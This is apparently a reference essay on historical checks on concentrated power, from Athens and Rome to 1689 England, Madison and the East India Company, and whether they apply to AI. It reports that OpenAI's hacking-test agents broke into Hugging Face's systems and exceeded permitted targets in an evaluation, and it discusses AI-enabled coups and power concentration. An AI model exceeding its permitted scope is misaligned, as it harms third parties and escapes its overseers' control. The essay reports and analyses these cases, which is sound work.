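# Historical precedents for controlling concentrated power, and whether they apply to AI

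## Concentrated power and the ways to check it

Power is concentrated when one person, firm or office can make very important decisions without anyone else's consent. Societies have tried to prevent this by dividing governments into branches, holding elections and keeping armies under law. They have also used charters, price rules, antitrust suits and public ownership to restrain very large companies. Artificial intelligence raises the problem again because a few companies build the strongest AI systems and a few governments are in a position to buy or command them. People disagree about who should be able to refuse what these companies or governments want.

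People looking for ways to check the power of AI companies often turn to older industries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Sitaraman (2026) quotes this remark and asks what treating AI as a utility would involve. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) uses the history of the railroads to warn that a bust could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), judged that the outside assessors now working at one AI company are far less independent than bank examiners. All three comparisons assume that lessons from power companies, railroads or banks apply to AI. They may, but that depends on why the older arrangement worked.

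### Basic terms

Private power is the power that owners and managers hold through property and contract. This lets a firm set its prices, turn customers away and decide what to build. Public power is the power of a state, which can tax, punish and use armed force, and binds people who never agreed to deal with it.

Separation of powers means having different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge cases under it. Checks and balances give each body ways to block or punish the others, as when an American president vetoes a bill or the Senate rejects the president's nominee. The two ideas conflict slightly, since a body that can block another takes part in the other's work. Levin's *The Separation of Powers* explains that James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, wanted each branch to share in the others' work only marginally, just enough to defend itself.

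Electoral accountability is the power of voters to remove the people who govern them. Madison did not think it was enough. He considered it tyranny for the same people to hold all the powers of government, even if they were elected. Levin explains that if the same people make the law, enforce it and settle disputes about it, a citizen they abuse has no one else to turn to.

Regulation leaves a company in private hands but sets rules for its conduct. Public utility regulation is the kind that comes up most often in debates about AI. It imposes duties on price, access, quality and entry. Lawmakers have applied it to railroads, electricity and banking and, as Sitaraman recounts, to blacksmiths and grain elevators. A common reason for it is natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two or more could. Antitrust law prohibits cartels, mergers that would remove too much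 competition, and abuse of a dominant position. It tries to keep rivals in the market so that customers can switch, whereas utility regulation often accepts that customers have no alternative and governs the terms of service. Utility law has a mixed reputation. Sitaraman notes that some people call it antimonopoly law, while others attribute the whole field to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates.

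### Companies, governments and the systems themselves

"Controlling AI" can mean restraining the companies that build it, the governments that use it, or AI systems that act on their own. A precedent that fits one of these tasks may be useless for another.

The case against leaving the companies alone rests partly on an ordinary argument about market power. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) looks at agents, AI programs that buy things, send emails and make bookings on a person's behalf. People switch fairly easily between chatbots, but an agent that knows someone's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave. Von Thun therefore expects the firms that control such agents to gain unusual market power. He rightly treats this as a separate danger from the break-ins that AI agents carried out against businesses and governments during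 2026, since even a perfectly obedient agent would give that power to the firm that controls it.

One worry about governments is that officials will use AI to escape the limits on their own authority. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forum writer nonplus (2026) estimated a 23% or so chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes through a company leader alone come to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures mix gut estimates with a simple model, so they deserve little weight. The more useful point is that a state can restrain a company from above, but a head of government has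 no comparable authority above them and has to be restrained by other parts of the state or by the public.

AI systems that act on their own are the least familiar of the three. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but only on one kind of task and in OpenAI's test of its own product.

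The older remedies work differently on governments, companies and AI agents. Voters can dismiss a president but not a chief executive. Antitrust can split a company, but it doesn't limit the power of a government that buys from both halves. A fine can hurt a company's owners enough to change what they do, but when an AI agent breaks the rules, the developer pays the fine, and it works only as far as the developer can control the agent.

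### How many developers there are, and how fast AI improves

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists the five largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five belong to American companies, so any check on them that relies on a developer's home government relies on the US government.

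Five is a reasonable working number for the leading companies, though it depends on where one draws the line. Epoch AI also keeps a wider database of companies near the frontier, which has no formal criteria for inclusion (Epoch AI, *AI companies*). The OECD, the research and policy body of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Some of them offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two counts are compatible because only a few of the many firms that can make a language model can make one of the best. None of the leaders has pulled away from the others. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capability. It is unclear how long this will last. Gahntz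 (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four different futures for the market, ranging from one where many firms supply cheap models to one where only the largest firms can afford to compete.

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in just under three years. METR extended its tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest models finish tasks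 that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers are less certain than they look. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, which makes a jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His correction makes the gains up to 2024 somewhat less impressive but has little effect on the later ones, which lie in the range where longer tasks are harder.

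A more serious objection is that METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The staff did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar" at such work, whereas those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task an agent can handle grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), whose data are a fair test of his view, estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four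 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks are far from doing a week's work unaided, although their success rate on the shorter ones doubled in seven months.

There is also some evidence that the pace is rising. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative,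 saying it could help other developers.

The slow and fast readings differ less in what they imply for designing a check than their proponents suppose. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. At that pace, a year-long inquiry would report on a model that the company had already replaced.

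Governments do part of their work through privately built software. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point to Palantir, which sells operational software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing, though it is not a frontier developer. They argue that states stay formally sovereign but come to depend on systems outside democratic control to see, classify and predict. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* covered a report with a similar warning about strategic and security capabilities. If the warning is right, governments may find it harder to stop a company, because they have a reason to go easy on a firm whose product they need for their own security.

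### When a precedent carries over

When an arrangement restrained a powerful body in the past, it did so through a particular mechanism, which worked because certain conditions held. If the same conditions hold for AI, the arrangement should restrain AI too. People who argue from precedent often skip the mechanism and its conditions, and rely on a resemblance between the past case and AI.

Resemblance is a sensible basis for deciding whether a body of law should cover a new industry. Sitaraman describes the historical test for which businesses counted as public utilities as "analogical", based on family resemblance rather than a checklist. But resemblance does not show whether a given tool from that body of law will work in the new industry.

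Refusing to supply a customer is an old way to restrain it. The main condition is that the customer cannot get the goods elsewhere or make them itself. AI developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The condition therefore holds only partly for these two, because several cloud companies would have to refuse together. It mostly fails for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because each belongs to a parent company with a vast stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a developer refused by its usual suppliers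 might find capacity elsewhere.

History offers few cases, and it is often unclear which condition made a check effective, so a confident list of conditions may be wrong. A precedent may still apply when one of its conditions is missing, because a law can sometimes supply it. Where nobody outside a firm can see its accounts, for instance, a legislature can require the firm to open them. The harder cases involve conditions that existed without any law. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end that need.

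### Four questions to ask of any check

Four questions help to find the conditions that matter. They are this reference's own device and not an established test.

1. Can the checker see what the powerful person or body is doing?
2. Can the checker act in time to make a difference?
3. Can the checker withhold something the powerful need?
4. Does the checker have a reason to do so?

The last two have a precedent in *Federalist* No. 51, which Levin quotes. Madison wrote there that the security against a gradual concentration of power lies in giving each department's officers the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. He saw that the means are of little use without the motives. The cloud companies, for example, could switch off a developer that rents from them, but they have a financial reason not to because they earn money from its business.

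A small example shows all four. A company's treasurer can send money from the firm's account only if the finance director signs too. The finance director sees the invoice and the supplier's bank details before she signs, so she has a fair chance of spotting an invented bill. She signs before the payment is made, whereas an auditor who found the same fraud the following spring would be too late to stop it. The bank will not pay on one signature, so she can block the payment by withholding hers. She would probably lose her job if she signed company money away to a fraudster, so she has a reason to read the documents.

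Any one of these can fail while the other three hold and the company's rulebook still requires two signatures. The treasurer may submit a one-line bill for "consulting", from which she learns nothing about the transaction. Ten payments a day may become a thousand, so that she has seconds for each and starts to approve them in batches. The treasurer may open an account at another bank that asks for one signature, so that he can make payments even if she refuses. Or he may get a say in her bonus.

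The four questions test whether a check can constrain power, but not whether it is worth having. In the same example, a finance director who refuses every payment she has not personally investigated would pass all four, but the staff would be paid late.

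## Dividing public power, from Rome to the United States Constitution

The Roman republic elected two consuls each year to govern the city and command its armies, and either could block the other. Democratic Athens relied less on officials blocking each other than on keeping anyone from holding office long enough to become dangerous.

### Athens and Rome

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athenians filled most public offices by lot, including the 500 seats on the council that prepared business for the citizens' assembly. Council members served one-year terms, at most two in a lifetime, so a rich or popular man could not campaign for a seat or keep one for long. Athenians elected their generals instead, because they wanted skill in war, and could re-elect them without limit. Pericles, the most influential politician of his time, led the city for years as one of its ten generals.

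Athenians used ostracism to remove a man who had become too powerful. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, each citizen later scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery, and provided about 6,000 people took part, the man named most often had to leave Athens for ten years. He kept his property, and nobody had to prove he had done anything wrong. Citizens could therefore act before he committed a crime, but they could just as easily exile someone who was merely unpopular. In about 416 BC two rival leaders, Nicias and Alcibiades, both risked exile. They told their followers to vote against a third man, Hyperbolus, who was exiled instead, and the Athenians seem never to have held an ostracism again.

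In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius described Rome's government in *The Histories* (translation of 1923) as a balance between the consuls, the senate and the people. A consul on campaign seemed like a king, because he levied soldiers, punished them and spent public money as he chose. But his legions needed supplies, and the senate could refuse them grain, clothing and pay. When his year of office ended, the senate decided whether to replace him. The people could reject any peace he made, and he had to account to them for his conduct. The senate in turn had to respect the people, because the tribunes had a duty to follow the people's wishes, and any one tribune could stop the senate from reaching a decision or even from meeting.

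Polybius thought that the people had to respect the senate too, since it controlled the public contracts from which many citizens made their living and supplied the judges in most important civil suits. This sounds more like a way to keep voters quiet than a check. Polybius watched Rome from the inner circle of Scipio Aemilianus, a leading aristocrat, as *Polybius on the Consuls* notes, and this may have inclined him to see harmony.

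In emergencies the Romans appointed a dictator, who outranked the consuls for up to six months. The senate asked for one and a consul named him, so a dictator did not normally declare the emergency that gave him his powers. Custom required him to resign as soon as he had done the job. The Romans used the office dozens of times before 202 BC but did not use it again for 120 years.

The tribune's veto broke down before the limits on generals did. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land, and a fellow tribune vetoed the plan. Gracchus had the assembly vote his colleague out of office. Later that year a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death. Polybius predicted that Rome's constitution would decay, but he may have added some of these predictions after the events of 133, according to a theory first put forward in 1902 and described in *Polybius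 on the Roman Constitution*.

In 88 BC the senate gave the consul Sulla command of a war in the east that promised rich plunder. A tribune then persuaded the assembly to transfer the command to Marius, an older rival. Sulla told his soldiers what they stood to lose and marched them on Rome. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers refused to go with him, but the men followed. After Sulla won a further civil war, an assembly in no position to refuse made him dictator in 82 BC, with power to rewrite the laws and no time limit. He gave up the office within about three years. In 49 BC the senate ordered Julius Caesar to hand over his army in Gaul, and he led it into Italy instead. He held the dictatorship for longer and longer terms until, early in 44 BC, he took it for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks.

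The senate still had the power to refuse supplies, but this restrained only a general who could not get them elsewhere. Caesar had conquered Gaul and could pay his men from the plunder.

Historians disagree about why the soldiers followed their generals. The traditional explanation starts in 107 BC, when Marius enlisted men who owned no land. They had no farms to return to and the state gave them none, so they looked to their commander for a reward. Critics reply that Rome had long been lowering its property requirement for military service and still conscripted small farmers. They add that soldiers in these years also mutinied against their generals, which does not look like personal devotion. In the 1970s, the historian Erich Gruen went further, arguing that the republic's institutions still worked in the 50s BC and that civil war destroyed them. The usual account is that the institutions'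 decay caused the war. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because Plutarch and Appian, who wrote the main surviving narratives, lived about two centuries after Sulla. Whatever the soldiers' reasons, once enough of them were willing to march on Rome, no official in the city could stop them.

### The English settlement of 1689

England's Parliament had long been able to refuse the king new taxes. Under the Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, this often failed to restrain the Crown because it found money elsewhere. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) describes how the Crown sold monopolies and titles and forced wealthy subjects to lend. In 1617 James I borrowed about £96,000 for one year at 10 per cent but did not repay his lenders until 1628. In 1640 the government of Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. The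 judges offered little protection, since the king paid them and dismissed those who ruled against him. North and Weingast point out that Parliament's refusals made matters worse, because they pushed the king to look harder for other ways to take his subjects' money.

A civil war, the execution of one king and the return of his son did not solve the problem of controlling the English Crown. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to towns that elected members of Parliament, to keep its opponents out. Those towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party most hostile to the king. James II might have escaped parliamentary control altogether if he had kept his own supporters happy. But he turned on them too, and in 1688 he lost the throne to his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange.

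The settlement that followed dealt with the army, money and judges. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act of the same year let officers punish mutiny and desertion by court martial, but it lasted only a few months, and Parliament then renewed it, usually for a year at a time. Neither law could physically stop a king whose troops were loyal to him. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) argues that the laws were valuable because a king who meant to crush Parliament would have to break them early, while he was still building up his forces, which gave his opponents time to organise. Parliament used its power over the army in 1699, after a war with France had ended, when it cut William's army in England to 7,000 men and made him send home the Dutch guards he had asked to keep.

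Parliament also stopped granting the king most of his income for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. Cox measures the change by calculating the share of the Crown's income that Parliament could threaten to end, discounted by 10 per cent for each year before the threat could take effect. He puts William and Mary's income at about £2.9 million a year, of which about £0.7 million was permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year or so. Discounted for one year, that is £2 million, or 69 per cent of the total, compared with 7 per cent under James II.

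With this hold over the king, Parliament had good reason to watch how he spent its money. It specified what he could use each grant for and audited his spending more often. Cox thinks these efforts would have been wasted if Parliament could not have punished the misuse it found. Over time, Parliament also learned to force out the king's ministers by votes of censure, a more flexible punishment than cutting off his income.

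Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure, and the Crown could remove them only if a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament asked for their removal. The Act of Settlement of 1701 put this protection into statute, but that part of the act took effect only in 1714, when a new royal family came to the throne.

Members of Parliament had a strong personal reason to use these powers. They represented people with property, who had lost money to the Stuarts and would lose it again if the Crown stopped paying its debts. North and Weingast argue that one reason Parliament did not then plunder the country itself was that it could not spend alone. The Crown had to propose an expenditure, the Commons had to grant it and the Lords had to assent. They concede that the designers worried far more about the king than about Parliament, and that Parliament became harder to restrain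 as the Crown's power declined in the later eighteenth century.

### Whether lenders trusted the new arrangement

North and Weingast's main evidence comes from government borrowing. A lender who expects the king to default will either refuse to lend or demand a high interest rate. The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and £16.7 million in 1697, after a long war with France. Its debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to around 40 per cent. The rate it paid on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, 5 per cent in 1721 and 3 per cent in 1731. North and Weingast conclude that the new constitution made the government's promises believable. It also helped that Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each loan and barred the Bank of England, founded in 1694, from lending to the Crown without parliamentary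 consent.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), however, found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. The rates also rose and fell with those in Holland, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Their earlier paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of holding British debt increased in the decades after the revolution. In their view, financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

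The two sides disagree less about timing than they appear to. North and Weingast's own figures show the rate reaching 3 per cent only 43 years after the revolution. They mainly disagree about what caused the fall, and the reply is persuasive on this point. If the government's rates moved with Dutch ones, they may have fallen simply because interest rates were falling everywhere. The City of London, borrowing on its own credit, had briefly paid as little as 4 per cent around 1680, while the old constitution was still in place.

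The amount of new lending is harder to explain away, because lenders would probably not have advanced nearly £16 million in nine years if they had expected to lose it. But tax revenue may have reassured them more than the constitution did. Cox finds that tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695. He attributes this to the settlement too, arguing that Parliament became willing to grant more once it could take the money back.

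Interest rates are only indirect evidence of whether Parliament restrained the king. Two other facts are better evidence that it did. The share of his income that Parliament could cut off rose tenfold, and Parliament made him disband an army.

### Montesquieu and Madison

The French political writer Montesquieu took England as his model in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that a ruler who both makes and enforces the law can write oppressive laws intending to enforce them oppressively. However, he wanted the branches of government to be only partly separate. As *The Classic Concept* recounts, he thought the executive should be able to veto laws and the legislature to impeach the executive. His picture of England was already somewhat out of date, because the king's ministers sat in Parliament and needed its support.

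In 1787, opponents of the proposed United States Constitution cited Montesquieu against it, complaining that it gave the president a share in making laws and the Senate a share in choosing officials. James Madison replied in *Federalist* No. 47 that they had misread Montesquieu, who objected to the same people holding the *whole* power of two branches but not to one branch having some influence over another.

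Madison then argued in No. 48 that writing down what each branch may do would not be enough, because the American states had already tried this and failed. Virginia's constitution declared that the branches should be separate, yet the state's legislature had repeatedly decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official review had found that the legislature had broken the state constitution in many ways. Madison called such written limits "parchment barriers". The people bound by them had strong reasons to break them, and nobody else was well placed to enforce them.

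Madison's remedy, in Federalist No. 51, was to give each branch the means and motives to resist the others. He expected the motive to come from officeholders' own ambition. A senator who let the president take over the Senate's work, for example, would become less important. Madison also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because officials are less free to resist people who control their income. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he favoured splitting it into two houses chosen in different ways.

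Madison's argument assumes that officeholders care about the power of their office. Levin stresses that such a constitution is an arrangement of people, not a machine, so it depends on them continuing to resist one another. Madison underestimated party loyalty, which can lead legislators to welcome a president's encroachments and has helped elected leaders elsewhere weaken similar systems from within. Proposals to build branches out of AI agents face a more basic difficulty, because an agent may have no ambition of its own to rely on.

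### The consents needed to raise and use an army

All three systems divided control of the army, but they placed the divisions differently.

| | Rome, as Polybius describes it | England after 1689 | United States from 1789 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on war | The people | The Crown | Congress |
| Who raises soldiers | The consuls | The Crown, with Parliament's consent in peacetime | Congress |
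| Who supplies the money | The senate | Parliament, usually for a year at a time | Congress, for at most two years at a time |
| Who commands | The consuls | The Crown | The president |
| Who can remove the commander | The senate, once his year is over | Nobody, by ordinary legal means | Congress, by impeachment |

Suppose an early American president wants 10,000 more soldiers to fight a foreign power. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both vote to create the regiments and to fund them. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and voters elect a new House every two years, so the president must win over a newly elected House to keep the army going. He chooses the generals, but the Senate must approve them. Congress must declare the war, and two-thirds of the senators present must approve any treaty to end it.

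The courts can intervene at any point if someone with a grievance sues. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain, George Little, liable for damages because he had seized a ship on presidential orders that went further than Congress had allowed. Such rulings give officers a reason to check whether an order is lawful before they carry it out.

Once the army exists, the president needs far less consent to use it. He can send troops into action first, and to stop him Congress then has to cut off funding for soldiers who are already fighting. This matters much more now that the country keeps a large army than it did in 1789, when the US Army had fewer than 1,000 men and a president who wanted a war had to begin by asking for an army. Congress has declared war in five conflicts, the last being the Second World War, while presidents have sent troops to fight in many others.

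### Why dividing power can make things worse

Adding a second officeholder does not always protect the public. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, use a mathematical model to examine when it does. They start from the fact that a constitution cannot provide for every situation, so officeholders always have some room to abuse their power. Elections help but are not enough, because voters can punish an official only after the abuse has happened.

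In a simplified example with invented numbers, a single ruler can take any part of a country's budget of 100 for herself, and staying in office is worth 40 to her. If she takes everything, she gets 100 and the voters dismiss her. If they promise to re-elect her as long as she takes no more than 60, she does just as well by complying, since 60 plus 40 is also 100. If they allowed her only 30, complying would give her 70, so she would take everything instead. The lowest limit the voters can enforce is therefore 60.

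Now a president and a legislature share power, and each can draw on the budget without the other's approval. They also share the benefits of office, so staying in office is worth only 20 to each. If the voters let each take 40, either gets 60 by complying. One who cheats can take everything the other leaves, which is also 60, so both comply. Any lower limit fails. With a limit of 30 each, for example, complying brings 50 and cheating brings 70. The public now loses 80, more than under one ruler. In their companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), Persson, Roland and Tabellini call this a "common pool" problem, because both bodies draw on the same money and neither bears the full cost of what it takes.

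The result changes if the president and the legislature must both approve every payment. If the president asked for the whole 100 for himself, the legislature would get nothing by agreeing, and voters would dismiss it, so it would lose the 20 that staying in office is worth. It would therefore refuse, and the president could take nothing. Persson and colleagues conclude that two bodies discipline each other when their interests conflict and neither can act without the other. They add that voters can learn more about what officials are doing when power is divided this way.

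The protection disappears if the president and the legislature can make a deal. In the example, the president could offer the legislature more than 20 for its approval and still keep most of the money. Together they are in the same position as the single ruler, and the public again has to accept losing 60. The Athenians had seen something similar when Nicias and Alcibiades joined forces against Hyperbolus. Requiring a second approval therefore helps only if whoever gives it cannot easily share in the proceeds.

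This result is theoretical and does not show how much real governments waste. It also does not mean that more division is always better. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) uses another model to compare presidential systems, which separate the executive from the legislature more clearly, with parliamentary ones. In that model, the parliamentary system wasted more money but came closer to providing the public services that people needed, because separate bodies can block useful spending as well as theft.

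## How Parliament took control of the East India Company, 1600 to 1874

While Parliament was learning to restrain the king, the East India Company, a trading company in London, was acquiring powers that normally belong to a state. By 1800 it collected taxes, ran courts and fought wars across much of India. Parliament took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to bring the company fully under control.

### From trade to taxes

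Elizabeth I granted the Company a charter in 1600 that gave its merchants the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The Company's larger shareholders elected its directors. Later charters added powers of government. Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*, which summarises research by Swati Srivastava, dates the right to raise ships and soldiers to 1661, the control of Bombay to 1669 and the right to mint coins to 1677.

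In the 1680s the Company attacked the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. By the 1750s the empire was breaking up. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and replaced him with a friendlier one. In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, and to run its civil courts. Clive expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million, when the British government's entire revenue was around £11 million. The Company spent the taxes on more soldiers and used them to conquer more land, which it also taxed.

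The historian William Dalrymple, in an essay reprinted by DT Next, writes that the Company's army had 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice as many as the British Army. Other estimates for those years range from about 155,000 to 260,000. Britain was also quickly enlarging its own army to fight France, so the two-to-one ratio is doubtful.

Dalrymple writes that around one in 20 members of Parliament sat on the Company's board. This cannot have been true at any one time, because one in 20 members of the House of Commons would have been 28 people and the board had only 24 seats. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, finds between four and nine directors in the Commons from 1722 to 1747. A larger group of members represented the Company's interests: 57 in 1784, or 10 per cent of the House, and 101 in 1805, or 15 per cent. These counts do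 not show whether Dalrymple is right that about 40 per cent of members owned shares, since a member could own shares without acting for the Company.

### The price of a charter

Elizabeth's charter let the Crown cancel the Company's privileges with two years' notice. The Stuart kings used the Company's insecurity to get money from it. James I licensed rival traders, and the Company had to buy one of them out. In 1641 Charles I made it hand over pepper worth £63,283 as a loan, about half of which it never recovered. Charles II accepted 10,000 guineas and the promise of a similar gift every New Year's Day.

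After the revolution of 1688 the Company had to win over Parliament too. In 1695 the Commons investigated claims that it had spent more than £200,000 on bribing the king and members. As Robins (2006) recounts in *Out of the Shadows*, they traced £5,500 to the Duke of Leeds, the president of the king's council, and prepared to impeach him. The king closed the session before they could begin. Three years later a rival group offered the government a loan of £2 million and won the monopoly for itself. The two companies eventually merged, and from 1709 the united company bargained with the government each time its privileges came up for renewal. The main terms, mostly from Bogart's account, were these:

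| Year | What the Company paid or gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1709 | A loan of £1.2 million without interest | Monopoly for at least 18 years |
| 1730 | £200,000, and a lower interest rate on the government's debt to it | Monopoly until at least 1769 |
| 1744 | A loan of £1 million at 3 per cent | Monopoly until at least 1780 |
| 1781 | £400,000, not all of it paid, and three-quarters of dividends above 8 per cent | Monopoly until at least 1791 |
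| 1793 | 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British exports, and debt repayments that it mostly failed to make | Monopoly until at least 1813 |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of trade with China, and the government of its Indian territory |
| 1833 | The China monopoly and all its other trade | The government of its Indian territory for 20 more years |

The Company badly wanted its monopoly renewed, and only Parliament could renew it, so each renewal gave Parliament an opportunity to set terms. Until the 1770s, however, ministers mainly used renewals to raise money and showed little interest in how the Company behaved in Asia. The Company's loans to the government also made the monopoly harder to end. Under the terms of 1709, the government first had to repay the £3.2 million it owed the Company, which was about seven months of government revenue.

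### The rescue of 1773

Once the Company controlled Bengal's tax revenue, the government wanted a share. William Pitt the Elder, then prime minister, preferred taxing the Company's Indian profits to taxing the American colonies, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019). From 1767 the Company had to pay the government £400,000 a year.

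Few members of Parliament knew much about what the Company was doing in India. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, notes that only 19 of those elected in 1768 had been there, and seven of them were Company directors. The others could have learned a good deal from books and pamphlets, and Parliament had held its first inquiry in 1767, but most members regarded Bengal as the Company's own business.

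Members of Parliament changed their minds when the Company ran out of money. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, by Dalrymple's estimate, and the Company was also paying for wars in India. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and, to help it recover, let it ship unsold tea directly to America, where it would undercut local merchants. Protesters in Boston threw the tea into the harbour.

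In exchange for the loan, the Company had to accept the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and a council of four who could outvote him. It also set up a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their letters from India about revenue, war and government. Ministers still could not rewrite the directors' orders, and they saw everything late. A letter took about six months to reach India by sea, so a reply arrived about a year after the question. Three of the councillors had gone out from London hostile to Hastings, and they overruled him for two years until one of them died.

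### Fox's bill and the fear of patronage

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, who led the government jointly with Lord North, proposed a bill to transfer control of the Company from its directors to seven commissioners for four years. The bill named the commissioners, who were all allies of the government. The king would be able to dismiss them only if either house of Parliament asked him to.

The main objection to Fox's bill was that it would let his allies fill the Company's posts in India. The Company appointed clerks, judges, tax collectors and army officers there, and a young man with one of these posts could hope to come home rich. Directors gave the posts to relatives and to people whose favour they wanted. Opponents feared that Fox would use them to bribe members of Parliament, and so keep his majority whatever the voters or the king wanted. The Company's shareholders also argued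 that if Parliament could cancel one charter, no corporation's charter was safe.

Fox had a reasonable case for putting the posts under commissioners who answered to Parliament. The directors were already using the posts to buy influence, and giving them to the king would have strengthened the Crown, which Parliament had spent a century trying to restrain. But in practice the party that controlled Parliament would control the posts, and the bill's opponents saw no reason to trust that party with so many jobs.

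The Commons passed the bill by 208 votes to 102. George III then let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as his enemy, and the Lords rejected it by 95 to 76. The king dismissed the government and appointed William Pitt the Younger, who won a large majority at the election of 1784 with the Company's support. The king was not neutral, since he detested Fox, but the objection to the bill was sound. The bill would have taken power from the Company and given it to the people who already ran the government.

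Pitt's India Act of 1784 divided the Company's powers instead. A Board of Control, made up of six of the king's advisers, could read and change the directors' orders to India, and could send secret orders about war and peace. The directors still made the appointments, so ministers set policy without choosing most of the people who carried it out. The division was imperfect, because the directors came to let the Board's president fill some posts too.

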